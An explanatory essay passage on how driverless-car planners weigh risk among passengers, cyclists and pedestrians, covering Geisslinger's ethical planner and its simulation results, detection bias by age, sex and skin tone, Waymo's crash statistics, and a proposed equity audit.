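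A driverless car's planner also has to weigh risk against time, because all driving carries some risk. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation recommended valuing the prevention of a death at $9.4 million and an hour of a traveller's time at $13.30. By these figures, saving one passenger ten seconds would justify about a 1 in 250 million chance of killing someone. That trade-off may be sensible for a road agency, whose projects spread the time savings and the risk over much the same public, but in a driverless car the passenger saves the time while a cyclist may bear the risk.

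### Equal totals, unequal risks

Over millions of trips, small shifts of this kind can add up to the difference between Programs A and B in Awad and colleagues' example. Both programs save 80 lives, but B does almost nothing for cyclists.

Each person's risk also depends on the size of their group. In this example, there are one million passengers and 100,000 cyclists, and nobody belongs to both groups. The table gives each person's risk in deaths per million people. It also includes two invented programs, C and D, because A and B alone make the choice look too easy.

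| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total deaths | Risk per passenger | Risk per cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional cars** | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 200 |
| **Program A** | 15 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 50 |
| **Program B** | 1 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 190 |
| **Program C** | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 80 |
| **Program D** | 60 | 6 | 66 | 60 | 60 |

Minimising total deaths gives no reason to choose between programs A and B. Equalising risk favours A, because the gap between a cyclist's risk and a passenger's is 35 under A and 189 under B. Protecting the worst-off person also favours A, because that person is a cyclist under both programs and faces a risk of 50 under A and 190 under B.

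With all four programs available, each of the three principles leads to a different choice. Minimising total deaths means choosing C. Equalising risk means choosing D, even though D is more dangerous than A for both passengers and cyclists. Philosophers call this problem *levelling down*, and it is a good reason not to use equality as the only principle. Protecting the worst-off means choosing A, but A results in eleven more passenger deaths than C and three fewer cyclist deaths.

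Choosing how to calculate and compare risks is also a moral choice. Under A, a cyclist's risk is 3.3 times a passenger's, up from 2.5 times with conventional cars, although the gap has shrunk from 120 to 35. A cycling group could truthfully cite the ratio to say that A had made the roads less equal, while the manufacturer could cite the gap to say that A had made them more equal. The results also depend on who counts as a cyclist. If the definition included two million people who ride only occasionally, each cyclist's risk would be 2.5 under A and 9.5 under B. Passengers would then be the worst-off group under A, and both fairness principles would favour B.

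### A planner with ethical principles built in

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp combined several such principles in one working planner, partly in response to the EU expert group's recommendations. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

To estimate probabilities, a neural network predicts where each road user will probably go and how uncertain that is. To estimate severity, the planner first works out how suddenly a collision would change each party's speed:

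change in speed = (other party's mass ÷ combined mass) × closing speed

If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 8 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 7.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. A second formula turns this change, Δv, into a harm score H between 0 and 1:

H = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c₂))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from US crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and people without that protection. The last constant, c₂, depends on where the impact occurs. The score uses the probability of at least a serious injury, so it ignores age and gender and does not distinguish a serious injury from a death. The researchers wanted to avoid ranking these harms, but treating them alike is also a judgment.

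The risk part of a path's cost then has four terms:

- *Average risk* is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users.
- *Inequality* is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- *Worst harm* is the highest harm score that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence.
- *Responsibility* is a discount for the risk to people who helped to create the danger.

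The planner multiplies each term by a weight, adds the first three and subtracts the fourth. In the truck and cyclist example, the path near the truck has an average risk of 0.9 and an inequality of 0.2, while the path near the cyclist has an average risk of 0.75 and an inequality of 0.9. If these two terms have equal weights, the totals are 1.1 and 1.65, so the car moves towards the truck. The inequality term protects the cyclist even though cyclists have no special weight. The worst-harm term makes no difference because the worst possible harm is 0.8 on both paths.

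The responsibility discount is the most contentious term. It multiplies each person's risk by a number from 0 to just below 1, so if a pedestrian who steps out illegally is given a value of 0.5, their risk counts half as much in the average. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. They leave the size of the discount to future research and public discussion, and concede that a car may not be able to tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life. Drivers also receive a small discount, because heavy vehicles bring most of the danger into traffic.

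Before comparing paths, the planner rules out any that exceed a *maximum acceptable risk*, unless all of them do. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) gives the example of a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with oncoming trucks. Without a limit, the planner overtakes because the time saved outweighs the risk. With a limit of one ten-millionth, it stays behind the scooter, even without a specific rule about overtaking.

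### How risk shifted in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner without the responsibility term, weighting the other three principles equally, in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Some scenarios were recorded on real roads and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that considered only the car's own risk and a standard planner that did not consider risk explicitly. The ethical planner put the car at about the same risk as the selfish one did, but it put pedestrians and cyclists at much less risk.

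Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the test with weights based on a survey and adds planners that follow a single principle. The table shows the total harm from the simulated crashes, on the scale where one person's worst possible injury counts as 1.

| Planner | The car itself | Pedestrians and cyclists | Other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
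| **Selfish** | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| **Ethical** | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| **Average risk only** | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| **Inequality only** | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| **Worst harm only** | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The ethical planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% compared with the selfish one. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, while the car's own harm rose by only 0.51. Most of the added harm therefore fell on people who had not chosen the planner, although Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm from pedestrians and cyclists to the car.

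The ethical planner was also little safer for pedestrians and cyclists than the planner that minimised only average risk. In these scenarios, considering other people's risk at all mattered much more than the exact mix of principles. The inequality-only planner was the safest for pedestrians and cyclists but led to much more harm overall, which is another example of levelling down.

The worst-harm planner did badly for everyone. It is based on Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off, yet it harmed pedestrians and cyclists more than the selfish planner did. This is probably because it ignores how likely each harm is, so it will accept a likely crash to avoid a slightly worse but very unlikely one. Protecting the person at greatest *risk*, as in the comparison of Programs A to D, is a different principle and does not have this flaw.

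I wouldn't read much into the small differences, because the totals come from a limited number of crashes and the other road users followed fixed routes without reacting to the car. When Geisslinger lowered the maximum acceptable risk tenfold, total harm rose from 12.00 to 12.73, apparently because slowing down or stopping can cause crashes when nobody else brakes. The planner also accounted for uncertainty about where other people would go, but not about whether the sensors had seen them correctly.

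### Counting the risk that others perceive

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise this planner for estimating everyone's risk from the car's point of view. Their own planner, from February 2026, makes two estimates for each encounter, one from the car's perspective and one from the other road user's. The collective version, which made other people safer but left the car slightly worse off, averages the two.

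They also tested an altruistic version that counted only other people's risk. It had the worst overall results in these simulations, because it put the car's passengers in considerable danger without consistently making cyclists and other road users much safer than the collective version did.

Considering other people's perspective doesn't always make a car more timid. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well, but waited for a larger gap when they could not. This seems sensible, but it depends on knowing how well other drivers can predict the car's movements. Tolksdorf and colleagues set that uncertainty by hand because models that estimate it are still at an early stage.

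### What engineers can settle

Engineers can measure how much a heavier vehicle endangers a cyclist, and they can discover that a principle backfires, as the worst-harm principle did. They can also test whether fairness is technically feasible. In Geisslinger's prototype, the new calculations increased planning time by 145%, but almost all of the extra work was estimating risks and responsibility, and only about 0.1% was combining the risks according to the ethical principles. Computing speed is therefore a weak reason for a company not to treat cyclists fairly.

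Engineers still need a way to set the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues say the weights should come from a social consensus, and Geisslinger's survey was a first attempt to find one. Participants answered nine questions about dividing risk without knowing which road user they would be. The average weights were 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for worst harm and 11.7% for inequality. The three principles could account for all nine answers from 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if they had answered at random.

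The principles seem to describe how people think about such cases, but the survey does not justify the weights. Its 247 participants were mostly German, 80% were men, and many were in their twenties. Geisslinger points out that an average of conflicting answers is a compromise, not a consensus, and suggests asking people which settings they could accept. The participants also gave about a third of the weight to the worst-harm principle without knowing how badly it would perform, so a better survey would show people the simulated injuries first.

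### Cars that learn to drive

Engineers increasingly train neural networks to drive by having them imitate human drivers or rewarding them for good driving in simulation. A trained network can contain millions of numbers, none of which alone sets how much a cyclist's safety counts. A critic could conclude that there is no moral default for the public or a regulator to set.

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained a driving program by trial and error in simulation. The program earned 25 points for reaching its destination and lost 15 for leaving the road, 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. These points are moral weights, although Li and Okhrin present them as part of ordinary driving. They make hitting a pedestrian or cyclist one and a half times as bad as hitting another vehicle, and as bad as leaving the road.

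Li and Okhrin then added a limit on "ethical" cost, calculated from average risk, inequality and worst harm, much as in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. The program had to collect as many points as possible while staying under the limit. Li and Okhrin trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars and tested it on 75 new ones. The table shows the average risk scores under the strictest limit.

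| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| **Points only** | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| **Limit on the car's own risk** | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| **Limit on ethical cost** | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Scores varied so much between scenes that the ranking of the last two rows is uncertain, but both programs were far safer for other people than the one trained on points alone. In one scene, the points-only program squeezed past a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the program with the ethical limit stayed behind. Both programs had trained with the same 15-point penalty for hitting a cyclist, so the penalty alone wasn't enough to teach the program to keep its distance.

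A program can also learn a different default from the one engineers write into its training. Dangerous moments are rare, so the program may learn little from them. Li and Okhrin had to replay these moments more often during training before the program kept to the limit. A simpler version with no memory of earlier moments imposed more risk on others under the ethical limit (0.213) than under the selfish one (0.158).

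For a network that imitates human drivers, the main moral choice is which drivers it copies. Engineers could remove every recording in which a driver passes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. They could also add conventional software that rejects the network's chosen path if it comes too close to a cyclist. In Li and Okhrin's design, the network chooses only a target speed, a position in the lane and the time to get there, so such a check would be fairly easy to add.

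Someone still has to test the finished car. Geisslinger considers requiring companies to disclose their software, but notes that this is no use if people can't interpret it. The alternative is to test the car in situations where different principles recommend clearly different paths. In some of the 2,000 scenarios, those paths were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. In most individual scenarios, though, the difference between a selfish and an ethical planner was hardly noticeable, so a tester would need many runs.

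With enough runs, a tester could estimate how much weight a learned car gives to each person's risk, even if no engineer set that weight. Suppose the car faces the two paths from the first example and takes each of them half the time. Moving towards the truck adds 0.7 to the passenger's risk and takes 0.4 off the cyclist's. If the even split means that the car treats the paths as equally good, it is in effect counting the cyclist's risk 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75 times as much as the passenger's. The figure might be quite different at a junction or at night, so it would be worth estimating there too.

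A fixed rule, such as keeping at least 1.5 metres from a cyclist, is easier to check. If a car follows the rule in all 3,000 independent simulated passes, a tester can be about 95% confident that it breaks the rule in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such passes. The company would have to repeat the test after each software update, and real roads will contain situations that the simulation left out.

Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, argues that testing a learning system requires a precise definition of ethically acceptable behaviour, which nobody has yet found. Hölzer proposes that cars should brake rather than swerve by default in a crash. This default is simple to test, but it doesn't settle how risk should be shared in ordinary driving. Hölzer also warns that a system can reduce total crashes while shifting danger from passengers to pedestrians and cyclists, so a test should report results for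 each group separately. Germany's minimum passing distance is a usable definition of acceptable behaviour for one manoeuvre. Where no such rule exists, a tester can measure how a car divides risk but has no agreed standard for judging whether the division is fair.

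## Checking whom the systems protect less well

A planner can only weigh the risk to people the car has detected. Suppose a car gives children and adults the same weight, but fails to detect 2 in 1,000 of the children who step in front of it and 1 in 1,000 of the adults. The car is then twice as likely to overlook a child as an adult, despite the equal weights. That difference is a moral default even though no engineer chose it, and reading the planner's weights won't reveal it.

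### The dispute about skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, ran eight versions of two widely used detection programs on street photographs from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They divided the pedestrians into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns.

A detector draws a box around each person it finds. On a strict measure, which accepts a box only if it closely matches the true one, the detectors scored 67.1 on average for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. On a looser measure, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. So the detectors found both groups about equally well, but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A misplaced box still indicates to the planner that somebody is there, but the position may be wrong.

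The test set contained only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a score for this group could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a gap of five points would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. The gap remained when they left out partly hidden people. It reversed in the night photographs, but only 15 of the people in them had darker skin.

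A larger test seemed to confirm the finding. In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), Li, Sarro and colleagues tested eight detectors on photographs that included 789 darker-skinned people. They reported that the detectors missed darker-skinned people 7.5 percentage points more often than lighter-skinned people. Two detectors accounted for nearly all of this gap. One of them, YOLOX, missed 39% of darker-skinned people and 8% of lighter-skinned people.

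Li and colleagues' revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports an average gap of 0.44 points, which is not statistically significant. Where an individual detector showed a significant difference, it missed more lighter-skinned people. YOLOX now missed fewer than 5% of darker-skinned people at every level of image contrast, so the first result probably came from a testing mistake rather than from the detector. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that, on a different set of photographs, a detector did better on darker skin by most measures.

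These results don't support a general claim that detectors overlook darker-skinned people, but they don't show that any particular car is free of this bias, since one detector can have it even if others don't.

### Children, and women at night

The evidence on age is much stronger. In the revised version, the eight detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults on average, and each missed a larger share of children than of adults. A child fills less of the image than an adult at the same distance, and detectors are worse at finding small objects.

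The table averages Li and colleagues' original day and night figures for the four detectors designed specifically for pedestrians. The revision did not change these detectors' overall results for children.

| Share of people missed | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| **Adults** | 29% | 63% |
| **Children** | 49% | 80% |
| **Men** | 28% | 58% |
| **Women** | 28% | 63% |

Darkness made detection much worse for everyone and created a gap between men and women that did not exist by day. The figures for children at night are rough, because the main collection of night photographs contained only 68 children.

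Newer detectors have other weaknesses. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three variants of the more recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians in European cities. The detectors missed more people who stood with their legs together and more people seen from the side, which is how a person crossing the road usually appears to an approaching car. They also missed people more often when the lower body was hidden, as it can be when someone steps out from behind a parked car, than when the head was hidden. The detector that missed the fewest people overall also had the smallest differences between groups, so accuracy and fairness need not conflict. The study did not test age, sex or skin tone.

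### Research detectors and real cars

The 44% miss rate for children, like the other results, comes from research programs that look at single photographs, not from cars on the road. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) warns that any bias in real cars will most likely differ, because most of them also use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and because a car gets many views of the same pedestrian as it approaches.

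Repeated views help detectors find more people, but they don't necessarily make detection more equal. If a detector had five independent chances to find each person, it would miss a child all five times in about 1.6% of cases (0.439 to the fifth power) and an adult in about 0.08%. Both would go unseen far less often than with one view, but the child would be about 20 times as likely as the adult to be missed, instead of about twice as likely. Real views aren't independent, since a parked van can hide a child in all five, so these numbers only illustrate how a low overall miss rate can still leave children less well protected than adults.

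A car must also stop for the pedestrians it detects. Some researchers want general-purpose language models to help make driving decisions, and these models may have learned human prejudices. US studies have found that Black pedestrians wait about 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on written descriptions of 3,157 real street scenes in which someone was about to cross, adding one personal detail at a time.

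Qwen-3, a small model, chose to stop for 61% of pedestrians described as female, compared with 92% when the description gave no gender. It stopped for only 10% of those described as paralysed. This may reflect an assumption that a paralysed person could not step into the road, but a car that relied on that assumption would endanger wheelchair users. The much larger GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and most of its differences between groups were not significant. None of these models is known to drive a robotaxi, so the results are a reason to test such models before anyone uses them in a car.

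### What the crash records show

Crash records cover the whole car, including its sensors, planner and brakes. The largest set comes from Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page where the company compares its cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. The table shows crashes that injured someone, regardless of who was at fault. The totals in the last row are calculated from Waymo's percentages and include crash types not listed here.

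| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With a pedestrian** | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| **With a cyclist** | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| **With a motorcyclist** | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| **One vehicle hits another from behind** | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| **All injury crashes** | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The human baseline comes from police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be roughly 74%. The baseline represents the average driver, which is a lower standard than the careful and competent driver in British law.

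Waymo chose these methods, but peer-reviewed papers describe them, and outsiders can download the data and check the arithmetic. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that a separate analysis by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The institute is not entirely independent of Waymo, whose page lists it as a research partner.

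Pedestrians and cyclists have clearly benefited, but it is too early to say that cyclists have benefited less. The cyclist figure is based on only nine crashes. Chance alone could have produced anything from about 4 to 17, so the reduction could be anywhere between 74% and 94%.

Passengers are harder to assess because Waymo does not count their injuries separately. The nearest substitute is the number of crashes that set off airbags. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were 95% less frequent than in the human baseline. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those that set off airbags only in another vehicle. These were only about 56% less frequent, at 0.24 per million miles compared with 0.55 in the baseline. People inside Waymo's cars therefore seem to have gained more than people in the vehicles those cars collide with.

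Jang studied the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from several companies and found that the driverless car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. This doesn't show that the software favours passengers. Careful software can prevent a car from hitting the vehicle in front but has less control over whether the car is hit from behind. Abrupt braking by the driverless car could also cause it to be hit from behind, though Jang saw no sign of this in the data.

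Waymo's breakdown has no rows for children, older people, wheelchair users or people with darker skin. Even if it did, seven pedestrian crashes would be far too few to compare these groups. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about its competitors. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that in San Francisco, Waymo crashed less often per mile than human drivers, while Cruise crashed considerably more often.

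### A rising share is not a rising risk

Waymo had almost 50% fewer rear-end injury crashes than expected with human drivers. These crashes still made up a larger share of its injury crashes, 48% rather than about 17%, because it had an even larger reduction in other types of crash.

In an invented city, driverless cars replace human drivers and travel the same distance. The last column shows what happens if many cyclists also stop riding.

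| | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Driverless cars, less cycling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyclists injured** | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| **Other people injured** | 900 | 200 | 200 |
| **Cyclists' share of injuries** | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| **Distance cycled (million km)** | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| **Cyclists injured per million km** | 10 | 5 | 12.5 |

In both cases, total injuries fall by 75% and the cyclists' share doubles. In the middle column, each kilometre of cycling is half as dangerous as before. Cyclists can still object that their injuries fell by 50% while everyone else's fell by 78%, but their objection is to how the improvement was shared. In the last column, each kilometre of cycling is more dangerous than before, and cyclists' injuries fell only because people cycled much less. The two cases differ only in the distance cycled, so an audit that counts injuries without measuring exposure can't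 distinguish them.

### How an equity audit would work

An equity audit checks whether a system that is already in use protects some groups less well than others. For driverless cars, it could have five steps:

1. *Define the groups.* The auditors choose them before seeing any results. They start with types of road user and then add age, sex, skin tone and disability, by day and by night. Cycling and disability organisations could point out groups that engineers have forgotten. *PMMA* (2026) notes that few public datasets distinguish pedestrians who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes, and offers more than 28,000 labelled images to help fill the gap.
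2. *Measure exposure.* The car's mileage is a start, but the number of times it meets a member of each group is better. A company's cars may rarely pass a school at closing time, in which case a low number of injured children proves little.
3. *Compare detection and injury rates.* The auditors run the company's whole system on recorded encounters and note how far away each person was when the system first recognised them. At 40 km/h, a delay of half a second brings the car 5.6 metres closer. They then compare injuries per encounter, along with close passes and hard braking, which are common enough to compare even for small groups.
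4. *Publish.* The report gives the counts and the uncertainty for every group, and names the groups that were too small to judge.
5. *Correct and test again.* The company fixes what it can, and the auditors repeat the measurements after the software changes.

In the third step, the auditors would have to use the company's actual settings. A detector gives a confidence score to each box it draws around an object, and engineers decide how high the score must be before the car reacts. One detector in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' study missed 7% of pedestrians when every box counted and 61% when only boxes scoring at least 0.75 did.

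Corrections don't have to make anyone else less safe. When Wilson and colleagues made darker-skinned people count three times as much in training, the strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. To protect children better, a company could add sensors, such as the thermal cameras that *LTV-YOLO* (2026) proposes for spotting young pedestrians. It could also slow its cars near schools, which would help even if detection didn't improve.

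Labelling people by age or skin tone raises privacy problems, and some countries may restrict photographing children. Auditors could avoid some of these problems by staging encounters on a test track with adult volunteers and child-sized dummies.

### Who could do it

The company is best placed to run an audit because it has the recordings and the software, but it also has a reason to withhold bad results. A regulator with the power to demand data could run the audit itself or appoint an independent auditor. Waymo says a third party has already audited its remote-assistance programme, in which staff advise cars in unusual situations, so an outside audit of detection would have some precedent.

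University researchers mostly have to rely on crash reports. In the United States, a federal order requires companies to report crashes of automated cars, including many too minor for the police. These reports have serious gaps:

- *Mileage.* Only a few companies publish it. Jang could therefore compare companies' mix of crashes with that of human drivers, but not how often they crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which estimates what insuring driverless cars should cost, takes its mileage from Waymo's own announcements.
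- *Injured people.* The form records the worst injury in each crash, not how many people were hurt at each level of severity.
- *Passengers.* The form has no field for how many people were in the car. Jang worked out from a question about seat belts that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers. An empty car can't injure its passengers, which accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often driverless and human crashes injured someone.
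- *Descriptions.* The companies write these themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read only the companies' descriptions recognised this in seven of them.

Waymo fills some of these gaps voluntarily by publishing its mileage and a list of its crashes. None of the files on its safety page covers detection errors, near misses or how closely its cars pass cyclists. Without that data, an outside researcher can show that Waymo's cars injure fewer cyclists than human drivers do, but can't check whether the cars recognise a child as early as an adult.

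Regulators could close part of the gap by changing the form to require every company to report its mileage by area and, for each injured person, their age group, how they were travelling and whether they used a mobility aid. To protect privacy, they could release the most detailed records only to approved researchers. Finding detection errors would still require access to the companies' recordings, because when a car fails to detect a child but happens not to hit her, there is no crash to report.
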